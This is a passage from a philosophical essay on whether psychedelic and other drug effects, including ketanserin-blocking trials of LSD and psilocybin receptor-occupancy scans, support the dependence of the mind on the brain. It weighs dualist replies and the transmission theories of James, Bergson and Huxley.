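Preller, Burt and colleagues (2018), in *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, gave 24 healthy people a placebo, 100 µg of LSD, and the same dose of LSD with ketanserin on separate occasions, in random order and double-blind. LSD alone raised scores on nine of the 11 scales of the Altered States of Consciousness questionnaire, including those for unity and disembodiment. With ketanserin, the scores did not differ from placebo on any scale. Ketanserin also blocked LSD's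 effects on how activity in each part of the brain correlated with activity in the rest.

Holze, Vizeli and colleagues (2020), in *Acute dose-dependent effects of lysergic acid diethylamide*, tested a stronger dose. Sixteen people took a placebo, four doses of LSD from 25 to 200 µg, and 200 µg an hour after ketanserin, one in each of six 25-hour sessions. Pleasant effects stopped increasing at 100 µg, but ego dissolution was greater at 200 µg than at 100 µg. Ketanserin reduced the effects of 200 µg to about the level of 25 µg, which people can still notice, so the block was incomplete at this dose.

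In these trials people took ketanserin before the LSD experience began. Becker, Klaiber and colleagues (2022), in *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, gave it an hour after the LSD, when the effects had already developed. All 24 participants took 100 µg of LSD in both sessions, followed by ketanserin in one and a placebo in the other. They rated the strength of any drug effect from 0 to 100:

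| Hours after LSD | LSD, then placebo | LSD, then ketanserin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 77 |
| 4 | 80 | 9 |
| 6 | 39 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 1 |

Ketanserin cut the average duration of the effects from 8.5 hours to 3.5. It reduced total ego dissolution over the session by about two-thirds, although the peak fell only from 81 to 67. Scores for mystical experience did not change significantly, probably because that questionnaire mostly measures the peak, which many people had reached before ketanserin took full effect.

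As with LSD, ketanserin prevents the effects of psilocybin and mescaline, according to the review *Trip killers*. In *Acute dose-dependent effects of mescaline in a double-blind placebo-controlled study*, ketanserin strongly reduced the effects of 800 mg of mescaline in 16 people.

### Why a blocker is better evidence than the drug alone

Giving people LSD can show that the drug causes ego dissolution but, as with ketamine, it can't show which of the drug's effects is responsible. The cause could be the rise in blood pressure, the stimulation of another receptor or the expectation of something extraordinary.

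Adding a blocker lets researchers compare sessions that include the same dose of LSD but differ in whether the drug can stimulate one receptor. If ego dissolution disappears, the routes that bypass the receptor can't have been enough to cause it. This comes much closer to meeting the interventionist condition that a manipulation should affect the outcome only through the supposed cause.

This inference holds only if ketanserin has no other relevant effects. Holze and colleagues and Becker and colleagues both found that ketanserin did not change LSD levels in the blood, so it does not appear to work by speeding up the drug's removal from the body. It also does not seem to block everything LSD does. In Becker's trial, LSD raised the blood level of BDNF, a protein that supports nerve cells, and ketanserin did not change that rise.

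Ketanserin is unlikely to dull every kind of unusual experience. In *Naltrexone but not ketanserin antagonizes the subjective, cardiovascular and neuroendocrine effects*, Maqueda, Valle and colleagues (2016) found that ketanserin left the effects of salvinorin A intact, while naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, stopped them. Ketanserin therefore interferes with psychedelics in particular, as expected if it works by blocking the receptor they stimulate.

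Ketanserin isn't perfectly selective for the 5-HT2A receptor, because it also blocks receptors for adrenaline and histamine and another serotonin receptor, 5-HT2C. Experiments with other blockers help to show which receptor matters. Millière describes a 1998 study in which risperidone, which blocks both 5-HT2A and dopamine D2 receptors, abolished the effects of psilocybin. Haloperidol, which blocks D2 receptors but has much less effect on 5-HT2A receptors, did not. The two drugs that worked, ketanserin and risperidone, both block the 5-HT2A receptor.

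The trials show that psychedelics need the 5-HT2A receptor to produce their effects, but not that stimulating it is enough. Lisuride stimulates the same receptor without reliably causing a psychedelic experience, and Ostrand and colleagues conclude that the receptor is far upstream of the experience. The participants' ordinary sense of self also survived when ketanserin blocked the receptor, so whatever normally maintains that sense evidently needs little 5-HT2A stimulation. The drug must disturb some later process by overstimulating these receptors.

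### Measuring the receptor in a living brain

Blocking experiments stop the drug from binding to the 5-HT2A receptor. Positron emission tomography (PET) can measure this binding while someone is having the experience. Researchers inject a weakly radioactive tracer that binds to the same receptor, and scan the person before and after giving them a psychedelic. The drug occupies some of the receptors, so less tracer binds, and researchers use the drop to calculate the percentage occupied.

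Madsen, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Psychedelic effects of psilocybin correlate with serotonin 2A receptor occupancy*, gave eight volunteers between 3 and 30 mg of psilocybin without telling them the dose. In a scan about an hour later, the drug occupied 43 to 72 percent of the receptors in the cortex. Five people had a second scan that afternoon, when occupancy had fallen to between 2 and 47 percent. Every 20 minutes the participants rated the intensity of the experience from 0 to 10.

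Occupancy accounted for 81 percent of the variation in these ratings, while the blood level of psilocin, the active substance that the body makes from psilocybin, accounted for only 35 percent. Dose alone did not determine occupancy, since one person who took 12 mg had more occupied receptors than another who took 24 mg.

This relationship is strong, but it comes from 13 scans of eight people, five of whom contributed two each. The researchers also had to estimate the ratings for the later scans, because participants had stopped giving them by then. Scores on the Ego-Dissolution Inventory rose with intensity too, though the link was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. The data are therefore better evidence about the strength of the experience than about ego dissolution in particular.

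Two smaller studies point the same way. The review *Molecular and Functional Imaging Studies of Psychedelic Drug Action* covers one in which 11 men took 20 mg of psilocybin. Those with a larger drop in tracer binding in the anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain, reported more altered experience. In *Human Cortical Serotonin 2A Receptor Occupancy by Psilocybin*, four volunteers took a lower dose, and average receptor occupancy was 39.5 percent. Occupancy was among the highest in both angular gyri, and stimulating the right one had produced the Geneva patient's OBE. This overlap could easily be a coincidence, because there were only four volunteers and they differed widely from one another.

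The occupancy evidence is correlational, so something else might drive both measurements. The blocking trials largely address this problem, and PET makes up for a weakness in those trials by showing that the drug reaches the receptor at psychedelic doses.

### Expectation and setting

People who take psychedelics usually know what effects to expect. Millière reports that personality, mood, surroundings, expectations and earlier drug use all predict how pleasant the experience is. People who fear that they are dying and resist the effect may be terrified, while those who expect to lose themselves and let it happen often feel blissful. Volunteers might even report ego dissolution largely because they have heard that psychedelics cause it.

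Expectations don't easily explain the result of Becker's trial, because everyone knew they were taking LSD in both sessions and so expected the same drug. Yet four hours after the LSD, the effect had almost disappeared with ketanserin and was still strong with the placebo. People may have guessed that they had received ketanserin once the effects began to fade, and the guess may have lowered their ratings a little more, but it could not have caused the fading that prompted it.

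Holze and colleagues asked the participants in their trial to guess their dose. Participants recognised 100 and 200 µg as high doses but couldn't tell them apart, yet they reported more ego dissolution on 200 µg. Their beliefs about the dose can't easily explain that difference.

Blinding still fails in one respect. Participants in Holze's trial never mistook LSD with ketanserin for a high dose of LSD, because they could tell that very little was happening. This is nearly unavoidable when a treatment changes experience itself, so no trial of this kind can keep expectations perfectly equal throughout.

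Expectation may also work together with the drug. Stimulating the receptor might make people's hopes, fears and beliefs unusually vivid, so that the drug supplies the intensity and the person much of the content. The blocking trials are compatible with this, since ketanserin would then remove the amplification. They rule out, fairly convincingly, that expectation produces most of the effect without the receptor. The person's contribution matters when people treat the content of a trip as a discovery. The receptor can explain why someone had an overwhelming experience of unity without explaining why they took it to be unity with God.

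### Three receptors and one kind of experience

Dissociative drugs and salvinorin A can also cause ego dissolution, although they act on other receptors. Millière notes that ketamine and psilocybin both produce high scores on a scale that measures the loss of the sense of being a single, coherent self. The evidence for salvinorin A is weaker. In interviews with 30 healthy volunteers, 17 percent described letting go of their sense of self, and 20 percent no longer felt that their body was their own. Ego dissolution also happens without drugs, in deep meditation and in acute psychosis.

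Some philosophers would see this as trouble for the claim that each kind of experience is identical to one kind of brain state. The argument goes like this:

1. Psilocybin, ketamine and salvinorin A can all produce the same kind of experience, ego dissolution.
2. They produce it through different kinds of brain state.
3. So ego dissolution is not identical to any one kind of brain state.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are doubtful. The experiences in premise 1 may seem alike only because people describe them in the same words. Millière points out that ketamine brings more disembodiment, psychedelics more geometric patterns, and salvia more illusions about the body. In a study by Maqueda and Valle, low doses of salvinorin A increased bodily sensations, and only a high dose made people lose all contact with their bodies. In an experiment by Ostrand and colleagues, an algorithm could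 usually tell psilocybin from ketamine by people's ratings of 18 statements, which shows that the drugs feel different overall. But none of the statements was about losing the self, so the experiment doesn't settle whether ego dissolution feels different.

The evidence for premise 2 concerns receptors, and a drug's action on a receptor is an early cause of the experience. On Polák and Marvan's distinction, a cause can't be identical to its effect, so a physicalist doesn't have to identify ego dissolution with the stimulation of 5-HT2A receptors. Cutting the power or pulling the emergency brake can stop a train, and the stopped train is in the same state either way. Drugs that act on different receptors could likewise disturb the same later process.

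If such a process exists, researchers haven't found it yet. Millière's candidate is the process that combines bodily signals to give people a sense of where they are. One study of LSD gives this idea some support, because people with more ego dissolution had a larger increase in connections between the TPJ, the region around the Geneva electrode, and the rest of the brain. But Preller and colleagues found that LSD reduced these connections when they removed the average signal of the whole brain from their data, a common way of filtering out effects of breathing and movement. When they left it in and compared LSD with and without ketanserin, the connections increased. Because the direction of the change can depend on one step of the analysis, the finding is a weak basis for a theory of the self.

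Results for psychedelics also disagree. In 15 people on psilocybin, ego dissolution was associated with weaker links between the cortex and the memory regions in the temporal lobes, but not with a breakdown of the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people think about themselves. With LSD, ego dissolution was associated with a breakdown of that network. Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires, since the psilocybin study used a combined score that also included geometric patterns. For ketamine and salvinorin A, Millière found no brain-scan studies that measured ego dissolution directly.

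Even if both premises were true, the argument would refute only a strict identity between kinds of experience and kinds of brain state. A physicalist could still say that each episode of ego dissolution is an episode of brain activity, as many already say about pain. The argument would not refute covariation either, since covariation allows different brain states to accompany the same experience.

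How precisely we describe the experience also affects the argument. If "ego dissolution" means any marked loss of the sense of self, the three drugs probably all cause it, but their effects on the brain, described as broadly, may also have much in common. If it means the exact state of one DMT user, who felt sight and touch merge and then felt that they had become the scene, other drugs may never produce it. To show that several brain states can underlie the same experience, researchers would need to describe the experience and the brain activity in comparable detail, preferably in the same people on each drug.

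## The argument from drug effects to the dependence of the mind on the brain

The ketanserin trials leave little doubt that LSD alters the sense of self by acting on the brain. Many philosophers and scientists think that drug effects like this one also support the much stronger dependence thesis. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Drugs change processes in the brain.
2. Experience changes along with them, in ways that vary with the dose and the receptor.
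3. The changes reach thought, mood and the sense of self as well as sensation and movement.
4. The best explanation is that experience can't exist without a working brain.
5. So, probably, a person needs a working brain to have any experience.

In *Matter and Consciousness*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1988) gave an influential version of this argument, which he called the argument from neural dependence and directed at substance dualism. He argued that if a non-physical mind reasons, feels emotion and is conscious, and needs the brain only to supply information from the senses and carry out its decisions, then drugs and brain injuries should have little effect on reasoning, emotion or consciousness. But alcohol impairs reasoning, lithium and cocaine alter emotion, and anaesthetics, caffeine and a blow to the head all affect consciousness. Churchland thought this came "close to being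 an outright refutation" of substance dualism. He did not think it threatened property dualism, since property dualists also hold that mental activity happens in the brain.

Churchland concluded that consciousness depends very closely on brain activity. Gennaro and Fishman went further and concluded that it ends when the brain stops. They argued mainly from brain damage, with drugs as supporting evidence. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing for the sceptics' organisation NESS (2007), argued from both drugs and brain damage. He admitted that such evidence is not a metaphysical proof, but he concluded that the brain is sufficient to explain the mind. This is a separate claim from dependence, because the brain could be necessary for experience without being enough to explain it.

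### What drugs add to the evidence from brain damage

Brain damage can have selective effects. In *The Dualist's Dilemma*, the chapter discussed in The Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022), Keith Augustine and Yonatan Fishman mention damage to one area on the left side of the brain that stops people naming tools but not other things. Drugs spread through the whole brain and rarely have such narrow effects, though they have other advantages as evidence.

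The effects of a drug wear off, so people can compare their altered experience with their ordinary one. This matters because, as the philosopher C. D. Broad wrote in 1925 in a passage Gennaro and Fishman quote, a patient who recovers lost memories thinks that the contents of his mind have changed, and not just his ability to tell other people about them. Most people with brain damage never get to make this comparison, and some don't notice that anything is wrong. Patients with anosognosia, for example, may insist that a paralysed arm has merely fallen asleep. Volunteers in a drug trial can usually make the comparison within a day, unless the drug has disrupted their memory, as salvinorin A often does.

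Researchers can also choose the doses and randomise their order, which nobody can do with strokes. The philosopher John Stuart Mill pointed out that we can't remove the moon to see what happens to the tides, but we can observe that the tides are higher when the moon is closer. Augustine and Fishman apply the same reasoning to drugs, noting that greater intoxication leads to more muddled thinking. The LSD trial by Holze and colleagues is a better example because it compared four doses in the same people.

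Some methods combine the advantages of drugs and lesions. Researchers can briefly disrupt one area of the cortex by cooling a small patch of it in animals or by applying magnetic pulses in people.

Drugs are also weaker evidence because psychedelics and antidepressant doses of ketamine alter experience without ending it, whereas a severe stroke can permanently remove an ability. Interfering more with the brain also doesn't always diminish the mind. Caffeine makes people more alert, and a strong dose of psilocybin can make them see visions in a dark room. Drug effects are therefore better evidence of how closely experience follows the brain than of what would remain if the brain were gone.

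### Distorted signals or a changed mind

The claims that drugs change the brain and that experience changes with it are secure, as the blocking trials and receptor scans show.

The claim that each type of sensation is identical to a type of brain process is much less secure than the claim that experience depends on the brain. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued for the identity claim in 1959, on the grounds that it is the simplest explanation of why sensations and brain processes go together. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, William Lycan (2009) replies that researchers have found hardly any matches between types of mental state and types of brain state. For example, many people might believe that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square, but neuroscientists could not describe anything that all their brains have in common. This example is a belief, although Smart's claim was only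 about sensations. Lycan's objection doesn't affect the argument from drugs, which doesn't need matching types and only requires that changing a person's brain changes that person's experience.

It is harder to show that drugs reach thought, mood and the sense of self. Someone who thinks the mind uses the brain only for input and output can explain many drug effects as bad input. A healthy mind that received false signals about posture and balance would reasonably conclude that its body was floating. The Geneva patient could reason normally during her OBE and calmly described what she saw, like someone wearing a faulty video headset. Floating on ketamine and seeing oneself from the ceiling are therefore poor evidence against this view, though people find these effects the most striking.

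Changes in character and judgement are better evidence. Broad imagined a cheerful, kind man who becomes gloomy and violent after a head injury. If the injury affected only the link between his mind and his body, his mind would still be kind, and his attacks on people would be expressions of that kindness. Augustine makes a similar point about PCP in *Dualism and the Afterlife*, a discussion on The Brains Blog. If a separate mind made our moral judgements, PCP should not be able to corrupt them, but it does.

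Ego dissolution is also hard to explain as bad input, because people who report it have lost the sense that anyone is receiving the input. Millière suggests that they lose it because signals from the body no longer combine properly. If so, even the basic feeling of being someone depends on what the brain supplies, which is a far greater dependence than the input-and-output view allows.

### Dualists who expect drugs to affect the mind

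Churchland's argument has a simple logical form. Let S be the claim that a person has a separate, non-physical mind, L the claim that this mind uses the brain only for input and output, and U the claim that drugs leave reasoning, emotion and consciousness largely unaffected:

(S ∧ L) → U

¬U

∴ ¬(S ∧ L)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ∴ means "therefore". If S and L were both true, U would be true. U is false, so S and L can't both be true. A dualist can accept this argument and keep S by rejecting L.

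Lycan thinks that dualists never held L, and that even Descartes knew the mind depended on the brain in detail. Lycan has been a materialist for forty years and has no sympathy for dualism, but he once played a committed dualist throughout a seminar. He came to think that the standard objections to substance dualism fail and that the arguments alone do not favour materialism by much.

He suggests two things the brain might do for a separate mind. The light that falls on the retina contains much less information than the rich scene people seem to see, so the brain might construct the scene from that light. The brain might also help the mind reason, as a calculator helps people with reasoning that most of them can't do without one. A drug that disrupted either function would disrupt the mind too.

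These suggestions cover perception and reasoning, but they explain mood less well. Someone who becomes calmer on lithium has not obviously received better information or a better calculator. Lycan adds that the mind and brain may interact constantly and intimately. That would account for mood, but it would also fit almost any other finding. Assigning so many functions to the brain also leaves little for the mind. Broad thought that what remained would be "so abstract and indefinite" that it would not deserve to be called a mind.

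Lycan considers the interaction problem by far the most damaging objection to substance dualism. Nobody has a good model of how a change in a neuron could affect something non-physical. He replies that philosophers don't have a good theory of causation in general either, and that dualists could make the problem easier by saying the mind is located in space, in the head behind the eyes.

That may be enough to show that dualism is possible. But the argument from drugs is about which explanation is best, and an explanation is weaker if nobody can describe its central step. Physicalists have a similar difficulty, the explanatory gap, so their explanation is better mainly because it is simpler. Lycan thinks simplicity should decide between two theories only when nearly everything else is equal.

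William Hasker revises dualism itself rather than giving the brain more functions. In his theory, emergent dualism, the brain and nervous system generate a soul, which is a thing in its own right and interacts with the brain. In his *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Myth of an Afterlife*, the book that contains both Fishman chapters, he accepts that mental function depends on the brain in an "intimate and fine-grained way". He thinks this dependence is a problem for Descartes's dualism but is what we should expect if the brain generates the soul.

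Augustine argues that once a soul exists as a separate thing with its own way of working, it should be largely independent of the brain, as a newborn is of its mother. Hasker replies that nobody can say in advance how much two interacting things may depend on each other. For example, a mathematician's result can be wrong because of a fault in her computer, although she and the computer are separate.

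The comparison only partly helps Hasker. The mathematician can still suspect that the computer is faulty, check the result by hand and remember that she is a mathematician, whereas someone intoxicated with PCP may lose the judgement needed to suspect that anything is wrong. The cases would match only if the computer's fault also impaired the mathematician's own thinking.

Emergent dualism also fits awkwardly with life after death. Hasker asked in 1983 how a mind that the brain generates could "fail to perish with the brain". He answers that God might sustain it or provide a replacement brain, but in the second case the mind would still need a brain. The philosopher Glenn Peoples, in *William Hasker at the Bridge of Death* (2008), argues that Hasker escapes the difficulty only by effectively giving up emergentism for a more traditional dualism. Hasker has reasons for his theory unrelated to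 survival, and he points out that the philosophers Karl Popper and Peter Unger held similar views without believing in an afterlife. He also admits that the neurological evidence is a problem even for emergent dualism, though he doesn't think it is decisive.

### The soul as the form of the body

Followers of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas hold that the soul is the form of the body, meaning roughly what organises its matter into a living human being. Edward Feser (2009) defends this view in *Churchland on dualism, Part III*. He argues that sensation and imagination are bodily and only the intellect is immaterial. But the intellect needs images from the imagination to work, so we should expect drugs and injuries to affect it. Similarly, smudging a triangle on a blackboard makes it less of a triangle, but this doesn't show that triangularity is made of chalk.

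Feser also compares the brain to the ink in a written word. If the ink smears, the word "bark" becomes unreadable. But the ink alone doesn't determine whether the word refers to a dog's noise or to part of a tree, or whether it means anything at all. The ink is necessary but not sufficient for the written word, and Feser thinks the same may be true of the brain and human thought.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks drug effects prove that the brain is sufficient for thought. It does little to challenge the claim that the brain is necessary, since a written word disappears with its ink and a drawn triangle disappears when someone wipes the board. Thomists who believe that the intellect survives death need a further argument for its survival. Hasker adds that they must give up their usual claim that rational thought has no bodily organ.

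Feser objects more generally that the main dualists of the past tried to prove that the mind is immaterial, as mathematicians prove theorems, and did not offer dualism as the best explanation of some data. It would have been silly to ask whether Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was the best explanation of the evidence. The comparison is fair if one of the dualists' proofs works, and Feser allows that they might not. Philosophers still dispute the premises of all of them, so anyone unsure about the proofs has good reason to consider the evidence from drugs as well.

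Moreland (2023), in *On the alleged explanatory impotence/conceptual vacuity of substance dualism*, draws a different distinction between what a person needs to use a capacity and what has the capacity. Smith may need a magnet to pick up iron filings that are out of reach, but examining the magnet would teach us little about Smith. In the same way, Moreland argues, a person might need a brain to think even though the soul does the thinking.

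But we can watch Smith do other things without the magnet, whereas nobody has a comparable, uncontested observation of a person without a brain. Moreland would say that we don't need one, because many dualists believe that people are directly aware of their own souls. However, LSD can remove the awareness of being a self, and ketanserin can prevent this. A soul might still exist when the person is not aware of it, but an awareness that a drug can remove is a less reliable guide to what the self is made of.

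### Where mental functions take place

Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar think that none of these revisions can save substance dualism. They argue that each mental function takes place in particular structures of the brain, such as vision in the visual cortex and spatial memory in the hippocampus, and can't continue without them, so mental life ends when the brain dies. They draw on brain scans, stimulation, injuries and genetics as well as brain chemistry. In a passage that appears in The Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife ch 6*, they call this "as close to a refutation of substance dualism as anyone can get" in such a case.

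Piccinini stressed on the Brains Blog that the argument covers every form of substance dualism, including theories like Hasker's. Hasker accepts the evidence that mental functions are localised in the brain, but denies that it rules out every other way of supporting the same mental activity after death.

The argument depends on the words "take place in". Damage to the hippocampus disrupts spatial memory, but that alone shows only that the hippocampus is needed, as Lycan's calculator might be. Mckilliam's two-way test, which the fusiform face area passes, supports Piccinini and Bahar better. Passing the test shows that the structure is part of the mechanism, but a dualist can still say that the mechanism has a non-physical part that no scanner detects.

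Piccinini and Bahar reply that we can't strictly disprove unicorns or fairies either, and that whoever claims something exists should supply the evidence. Lycan thinks this treats the mind too much like a unicorn. Dualists believe they know the mind through introspection, and don't introduce it to explain brain scans. That is a fair answer to whether minds exist, but it is less helpful on whether they are non-physical or can exist alone, because introspection doesn't clearly settle either point.

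Drugs contribute little to the case for localisation, because they act on many parts of the brain at once. But Gennaro and Fishman don't think the dependence thesis needs localisation. A mental function could be spread over the whole brain and still stop when the brain stops.

### From altered experience to no experience

Even if all the dualist replies failed, the fact that drugs alter experience would not by itself show that experience is impossible without a brain. Defenders of the dependence thesis usually extrapolate to that conclusion. The philosopher Paul Edwards argued that more damage to the brain brings more damage to the mind, so destroying the brain should end the mind. Richard Carrier, whom Gennaro and Fishman quote, reasons that if destroying parts of the brain destroys parts of the mind, destroying every part will destroy the whole mind.

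Carrier's inference works if the parts of the mind that damage can remove make up the whole mind. But consciousness might remain after all those parts were gone, as a bus remains after all its passengers get off.

Some people on DMT lost awareness of their bodies, their location and the difference between themselves and their surroundings, but still had an experience. Someone who thinks consciousness can exist without the brain could appeal to these reports. But the participants' brains were working the whole time, so the reports show that experience can lose much of its usual content, not that it can occur without the brain.

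Anaesthesia shortens the extrapolation from drug effects to death. If people under propofol have no experience, as their simple brain responses and the lack of dream reports suggest, then a drug has ended experience while much of the brain was still working. It would be surprising if experience continued after all brain activity stopped. A dualist who accepts that propofol ends experience has to explain why death would not do the same. McTaggart's suggestion that we need a brain only while we have one is a possible explanation, but nothing about anaesthesia makes it likely.

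The dualist can instead deny that the mind goes blank under anaesthesia, and suggest that patients may stay conscious but can't remember it afterwards because storing memories requires the brain. Patients' later reports can't rule this out, but for most patients there is no positive evidence of hidden experience, and the brain responses count somewhat against it.

This reply also creates a problem for people who hope to survive death. If a mind can't store memories while propofol disrupts its brain, it presumably can't store them with no brain at all. Gennaro and Fishman point out that most believers in an afterlife expect to keep their memories and beliefs. If consciousness survived death but forgot each moment as it passed, the dependence thesis would be false, but these believers still wouldn't have the afterlife they expect.

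### A Bayesian version

Augustine imagines sorting findings into two trays, labelled "minds require brains" and "minds do not require brains". The findings include, for instance, that minds decline when brains do and that some drugs bring on mental disorders. Each finding goes in the tray whose label would make it less surprising, and Augustine thinks nearly all of them would go in the first. The parapsychologist John Palmer objects that dualists predict these findings just as much as materialists do, and *Saving Our Souls From Materialism* contains a similar argument. Augustine replies that people can make any theory fit the findings by adding assumptions that nobody can test.

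Both sides have a point, because the second tray combines very different theories. Bayes' theorem lets us separate them. It says how probable a hypothesis H is once we have some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before we consider the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, which we get by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding up the results. P(H | E) is the posterior.

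Gennaro and Fishman write that "the destruction of mind by the destruction of the brain" is very probable if the mind depends on the brain and very improbable if it doesn't. But nobody has observed a mind end with its brain. We observe only that the person stops responding. A blogger at The Secular Frontier warns, in *The Evidential Argument from Mind-Brain Dependence*, against describing evidence in a way that already entails the conclusion. So let E be the more modest finding that drugs alter thought, mood and the sense of self in ways that vary with dose and receptor.

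The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They compare three possibilities: the mind uses the brain only for input and output, the brain transmits or filters the mind without producing it, or the brain produces the mind, which can't exist without it.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of E | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output only | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
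| Transmitted mind | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| Produced mind | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.50 |

The input-and-output view gets a low likelihood because it gives no reason to expect drugs to change someone's character or sense of self. The other two views get high likelihoods because altering the brain should alter the mind, whether the brain transmits the mind or produces it. Hasker's emergent dualism would need its own row, with a likelihood close to that of the transmitted mind.

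The evidence nearly eliminates the input-and-output view and barely distinguishes the other two. It still gives the dependence thesis some support. The input-and-output view is one of the two hypotheses on which a mind could exist without a brain, so nearly eliminating it lowers their combined probability from 0.67 to 0.50.

Augustine could object that the transmitted mind doesn't deserve an equal prior, since people might have invented it to fit the evidence. Suppose we give it 0.10 and the other two 0.45 each. The posteriors are then about 0.04 for input and output only, 0.17 for the transmitted mind and 0.79 for the produced mind. The dependence thesis now looks much stronger, but most of its lead over the transmitted mind comes from the priors, since the odds between them were 4.5 to 1 before the evidence and 4.75 to 1 after it.

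Hasker and Augustine disagree about something close to this. Hasker says that belief in an afterlife depends partly on a person's wider worldview, and that belief in God makes survival more likely. In Bayesian terms, he is defending a higher prior probability that minds can outlive their brains. Augustine compares this to letting a Scientologist's worldview influence the assessment of psychiatric theories. He is right that a prior needs justification, but that applies to a low prior too, and drug trials can't justify either side's prior.

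More trials of the same kind would add little. With these likelihoods, each finding multiplies by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, the odds that the brain produces the mind rather than transmitting it. Starting from even odds, it would take 43 independent findings to reach ten to one. But findings about further drugs aren't independent, because anyone who has learned that LSD and ketamine alter the sense of self won't be surprised if the next drug does too.

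## The theory that the brain transmits or filters consciousness

In his 1898 lecture *Human Immortality*, the American psychologist William James gave the best-known statement of the idea that the brain transmits the mind rather than producing it. He was replying to the argument that thought is a function of the brain and must therefore stop when the brain does. For the sake of argument, James granted that thought is a function of the brain, down to the finest detail, but he denied that the conclusion followed.

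### Three kinds of function

James pointed out that one thing can be a function of another in at least three ways:

- Productive: the object makes the effect, as a kettle makes steam, an electric circuit makes light and a waterfall makes power.
- Permissive: the object removes an obstacle. The trigger of a crossbow releases the string, and the bow springs back to its natural shape.
- Transmissive: the object lets something through and shapes it. Coloured glass passes only some of the light that reaches it, and a lens bends light along a certain path. The keys of an organ open the pipes in turn, but they don't make the air that blows through them.

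In all three cases, changing the object changes the effect. But smashing a kettle stops its steam, whereas the sun keeps shining after a stained-glass window is smashed. To get from "thought is a function of the brain" to "thought ends with the brain", we need the further premise that the function is productive. James thought physiologists had simply assumed this.

He asked his audience to suppose that the material world is a veil over a larger mental reality, and that brains are thin places in the veil. Some consciousness comes through each brain, in a form that depends on the brain's peculiarities. When a brain dies, its stream of consciousness disappears from this world, but the source remains.

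James claimed only that survival after death is possible even if our whole present mental life depends on the brain, not that anyone survives. In a preface to the second edition, he repeated that he had wanted to show only that the two are compatible. He was right about that, and nothing in the drug trials refutes it.

He also argued that the transmission theory is at least as good as its rival, which is more debatable. He said that, strictly speaking, science finds only that consciousness changes when the brain does, and that nobody can describe how a brain either transmits or produces consciousness. This is an early version of the explanatory gap, and it does mean that neither theory explains the mechanism better. But the transmission theorist also believes in a consciousness beyond the brain, for which the brain data give no independent evidence.

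In *Does Consciousness Depend on the Brain?*, Keith Augustine replies that when two things always vary together, we have good reason to think one causes the other. He cites David Hume, who noted that body and mind grow, weaken and decay together and thought it natural to conclude that they end together. James's coloured glass shows the limits of this reply. Changing the glass changes the colour, so we rightly conclude that the glass causes the colour, but it doesn't follow that the glass makes the light.

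James saw other advantages in his theory. Consciousness would not have to start from nothing in every new brain, though its existence behind the veil would be just as unexplained. The theory also allowed for mediums, apparitions of the dying and clairvoyance, some of which James believed were real. If knowledge already exists behind the veil, an unusual state of the brain might let it through.

### Bergson's veil and Huxley's valve

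The French philosopher Henri Bergson reached a similar view in "The Soul and the Body", a lecture in his collection *Mind-Energy*. He compared the mind and the brain to a coat and the nail it hangs on. The coat falls if someone pulls out the nail, sways if the nail is loose and tears if the nail is too sharp, but this doesn't mean that the coat is the nail.

Bergson held that the brain deals only with the part of mental life that can turn into action. He compared someone who could follow every atom in a working brain to a theatregoer who sees the actors' gestures but can't hear their words. He called the brain "the organ of attention to life" because it keeps the mind fixed on its present situation. In his view, our whole past still exists in the mind, and the brain masks all of it except what is useful now.

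Bergson's main evidence was aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. He said that when aphasia gets steadily worse, people usually lose proper names first, then common nouns, then adjectives and finally verbs, wherever the damage began. He argued that if the brain stored words in particular cells, the order of loss should depend on which cells died. He also pointed out that a strong emotion can bring back a word that had seemed lost for good.

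These observations suggest that damage can impair recall without erasing a memory, but they don't show that the memory is outside the brain. If each word depends on many cells spread over a wide area, damage almost anywhere would make every word harder to recall, and the words that were already hardest would go first.

Bergson nevertheless thought he had shown that most of consciousness is independent of the brain. He concluded that survival after death, at least for a time, is so probable that people who deny it have the burden of proof. This claim is much stronger than James's, and it depends on evidence like the aphasia cases.

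Broad revived Bergson's idea in 1949, in *The Relevance of Psychical Research to Philosophy*. He proposed taking more seriously the suggestion that the brain is "in the main eliminative and not productive". On this view, each person could potentially remember everything that has happened to them and perceive everything happening anywhere, but the brain shuts out almost all of it to prevent confusion.

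Broad wanted to explain telepathy and precognition, which he believed experiments had established. He relied heavily on card-guessing tests by Samuel Soal, whose results had odds of about 10³⁵ to 1 against occurring by chance. In 1978 Betty Markwick published evidence that Soal had manipulated his data. Much of what Broad wanted to explain therefore probably never happened.

The novelist Aldous Huxley applied the idea to psychedelics. In May 1953 the psychiatrist Humphry Osmond gave him 0.4 g of mescaline, and Huxley described the session a year later in *The Doors of Perception*. He proposed that each of us is potentially "Mind at Large", and that the brain acts as a "reducing valve" that lets through only the trickle of consciousness we need to stay alive. He thought mescaline made the valve leak by leaving the brain short of sugar, weakening the ego and its concern with space and time.

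Huxley was poor at forming mental images, and in his own session he mostly reported that ordinary things such as flowers and books seemed intensely present. He said other people experienced the more dramatic effects, including extrasensory perception.

Huxley's use of Broad was also misleading. He left out the word "potentially" when he quoted the 1949 passage, and he didn't mention that Broad was trying to explain paranormal knowledge. In *Nested hermeneutics* (2023), Adrian Webb argues that the quotation wrongly implies that Broad and Bergson supported Huxley's conclusions. Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes, in *The Bergsonian Metaphysics Behind Huxley's Doors*, is more sympathetic to the general approach but still thinks Huxley greatly simplified Bergson and slightly misunderstood him.

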